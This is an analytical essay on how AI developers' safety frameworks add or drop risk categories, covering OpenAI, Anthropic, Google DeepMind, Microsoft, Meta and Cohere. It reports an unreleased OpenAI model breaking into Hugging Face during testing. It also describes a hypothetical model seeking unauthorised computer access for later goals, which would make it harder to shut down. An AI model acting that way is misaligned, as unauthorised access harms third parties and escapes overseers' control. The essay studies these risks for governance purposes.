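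Many unclassified findings would at first fail the Preparedness Framework's requirement that a risk be measurable. Emotional reliance would have failed it in 2024 and might still fail the requirement that the harm be immediate or irreversible, since it develops slowly and some people recover. OpenAI eventually put emotional reliance in its baseline safety tests instead. That was a sensible place for it, but it means the framework can't be the only way for a new problem to get attention.

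Developers can also remove risks from their lists. OpenAI's three categories of 2025 do not include persuasion, which could have stopped GPT-4o's deployment in 2024. Google DeepMind does cover harmful manipulation, a closely related risk. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing its criteria but say that it does not explain how the excluded categories fall short of them. Written reasons would let outsiders see where the companies disagree.

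Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the assessors scored, the board approves changes and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This rule determines who can add a risk, but not what should prompt them to consider one. Anthropic scored 90% for letting staff raise concerns safely, including through anonymous reports of noncompliance with the policy, but a danger the policy never mentions would not count as noncompliance.

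Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the scoring. It dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the new version. Outsiders could therefore at least argue with the decision.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific than version 2.0. Version 2.0 named three internal councils and listed what the company would monitor after release, including misuse incidents and updated threat models. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function" and "post-market monitoring". It allows the company to update its safety arguments "if deemed necessary", so a new finding doesn't oblige anyone to act.

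Two other developers, Microsoft and Meta, each have part of a better rule. Microsoft commits to explicitly discussing how to improve its framework every six months, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any changes. This sets a deadline and puts a named person in charge of the review, but it doesn't provide a method for finding what the list is missing. Meta commits to designing new assessments when its threat modelling with experts identifies a new scenario, which largely explains its 63%. But it acts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss a danger that is still developing.

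### The case for a short list

Developers have good reasons to keep these lists short. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", with stronger requirements for reducing them. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to newer threats such as models replicating themselves, while others, including Steven Adler, had concerns.

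Strong safeguards are expensive, so a company can't apply them to every imaginable risk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI introduced monitoring in August 2026 that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so five measures that expensive would roughly double the cost.

A short list also makes it easier to act on weak evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused work on Astra before it was sure the model had reached that threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. By contrast, about fourteen months passed before there was a routine test for emotional reliance, which had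 no agreed threshold.

Some companies also argue that the evidence for certain risks is too immature. Cohere excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI from its framework because it considers the studies methodologically weak and the theories of harm unclear. Summerfield and colleagues made similar criticisms of research on scheming. But weak evidence is a better reason to delay expensive safeguards than to stop looking for a risk, because a company that doesn't look won't get better evidence.

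### The case for testing without a list

Stelling and colleagues argue that developers are building systems with unprecedented abilities that may pose dangers no one has anticipated. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, but some AI harms could be too large or too permanent for companies to wait and learn from them. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to search for unknown risks before release, using both their own staff and outside experts.

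Some researchers want a surprising result to trigger new risk modelling, and not just another test, because one discovery can affect several risks at once. Suppose testers find that a model tries to gain extra access to computers because that would help it with a later goal. The same tendency could make the model more useful to a hacker, harder to shut down and less predictable when it works with other models. The team would have to reconsider its assumptions about each of these risks, as well as adding a test for unauthorised access.

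An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives this argument some support. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's short list of risk categories already included cybersecurity. But The Next Web describes the framework as the document OpenAI used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and the break-in happened before release. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

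Open-ended testing might not have prevented the break-in, since the model was being tested when it happened. The assessors' other demand, that teams work out step by step how a model could cause harm, seems more relevant. A team that had done this for a model capable of hacking might have noticed that some of the paths to harm began inside the laboratory.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework with help from outside organisations, a month after it dissolved the preparedness team that owned the document. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A model that fails the review cannot advance, and the first review comes before the launch decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and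 oversee the judgements, so the independent part of the process is optional.

OpenAI has also agreed to let outside organisations evaluate its models during development and after release, partly to find risks it has overlooked. According to *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, they will examine safety arguments, critical safeguards, capabilities in the existing risk categories, and serious cases of misaligned behaviour. Both sides must define and agree on each request beforehand. An evaluator hired to measure a model's hacking ability may notice that it has an odd effect on its users, so the agreement should specify whether she can report this and who at OpenAI must respond.
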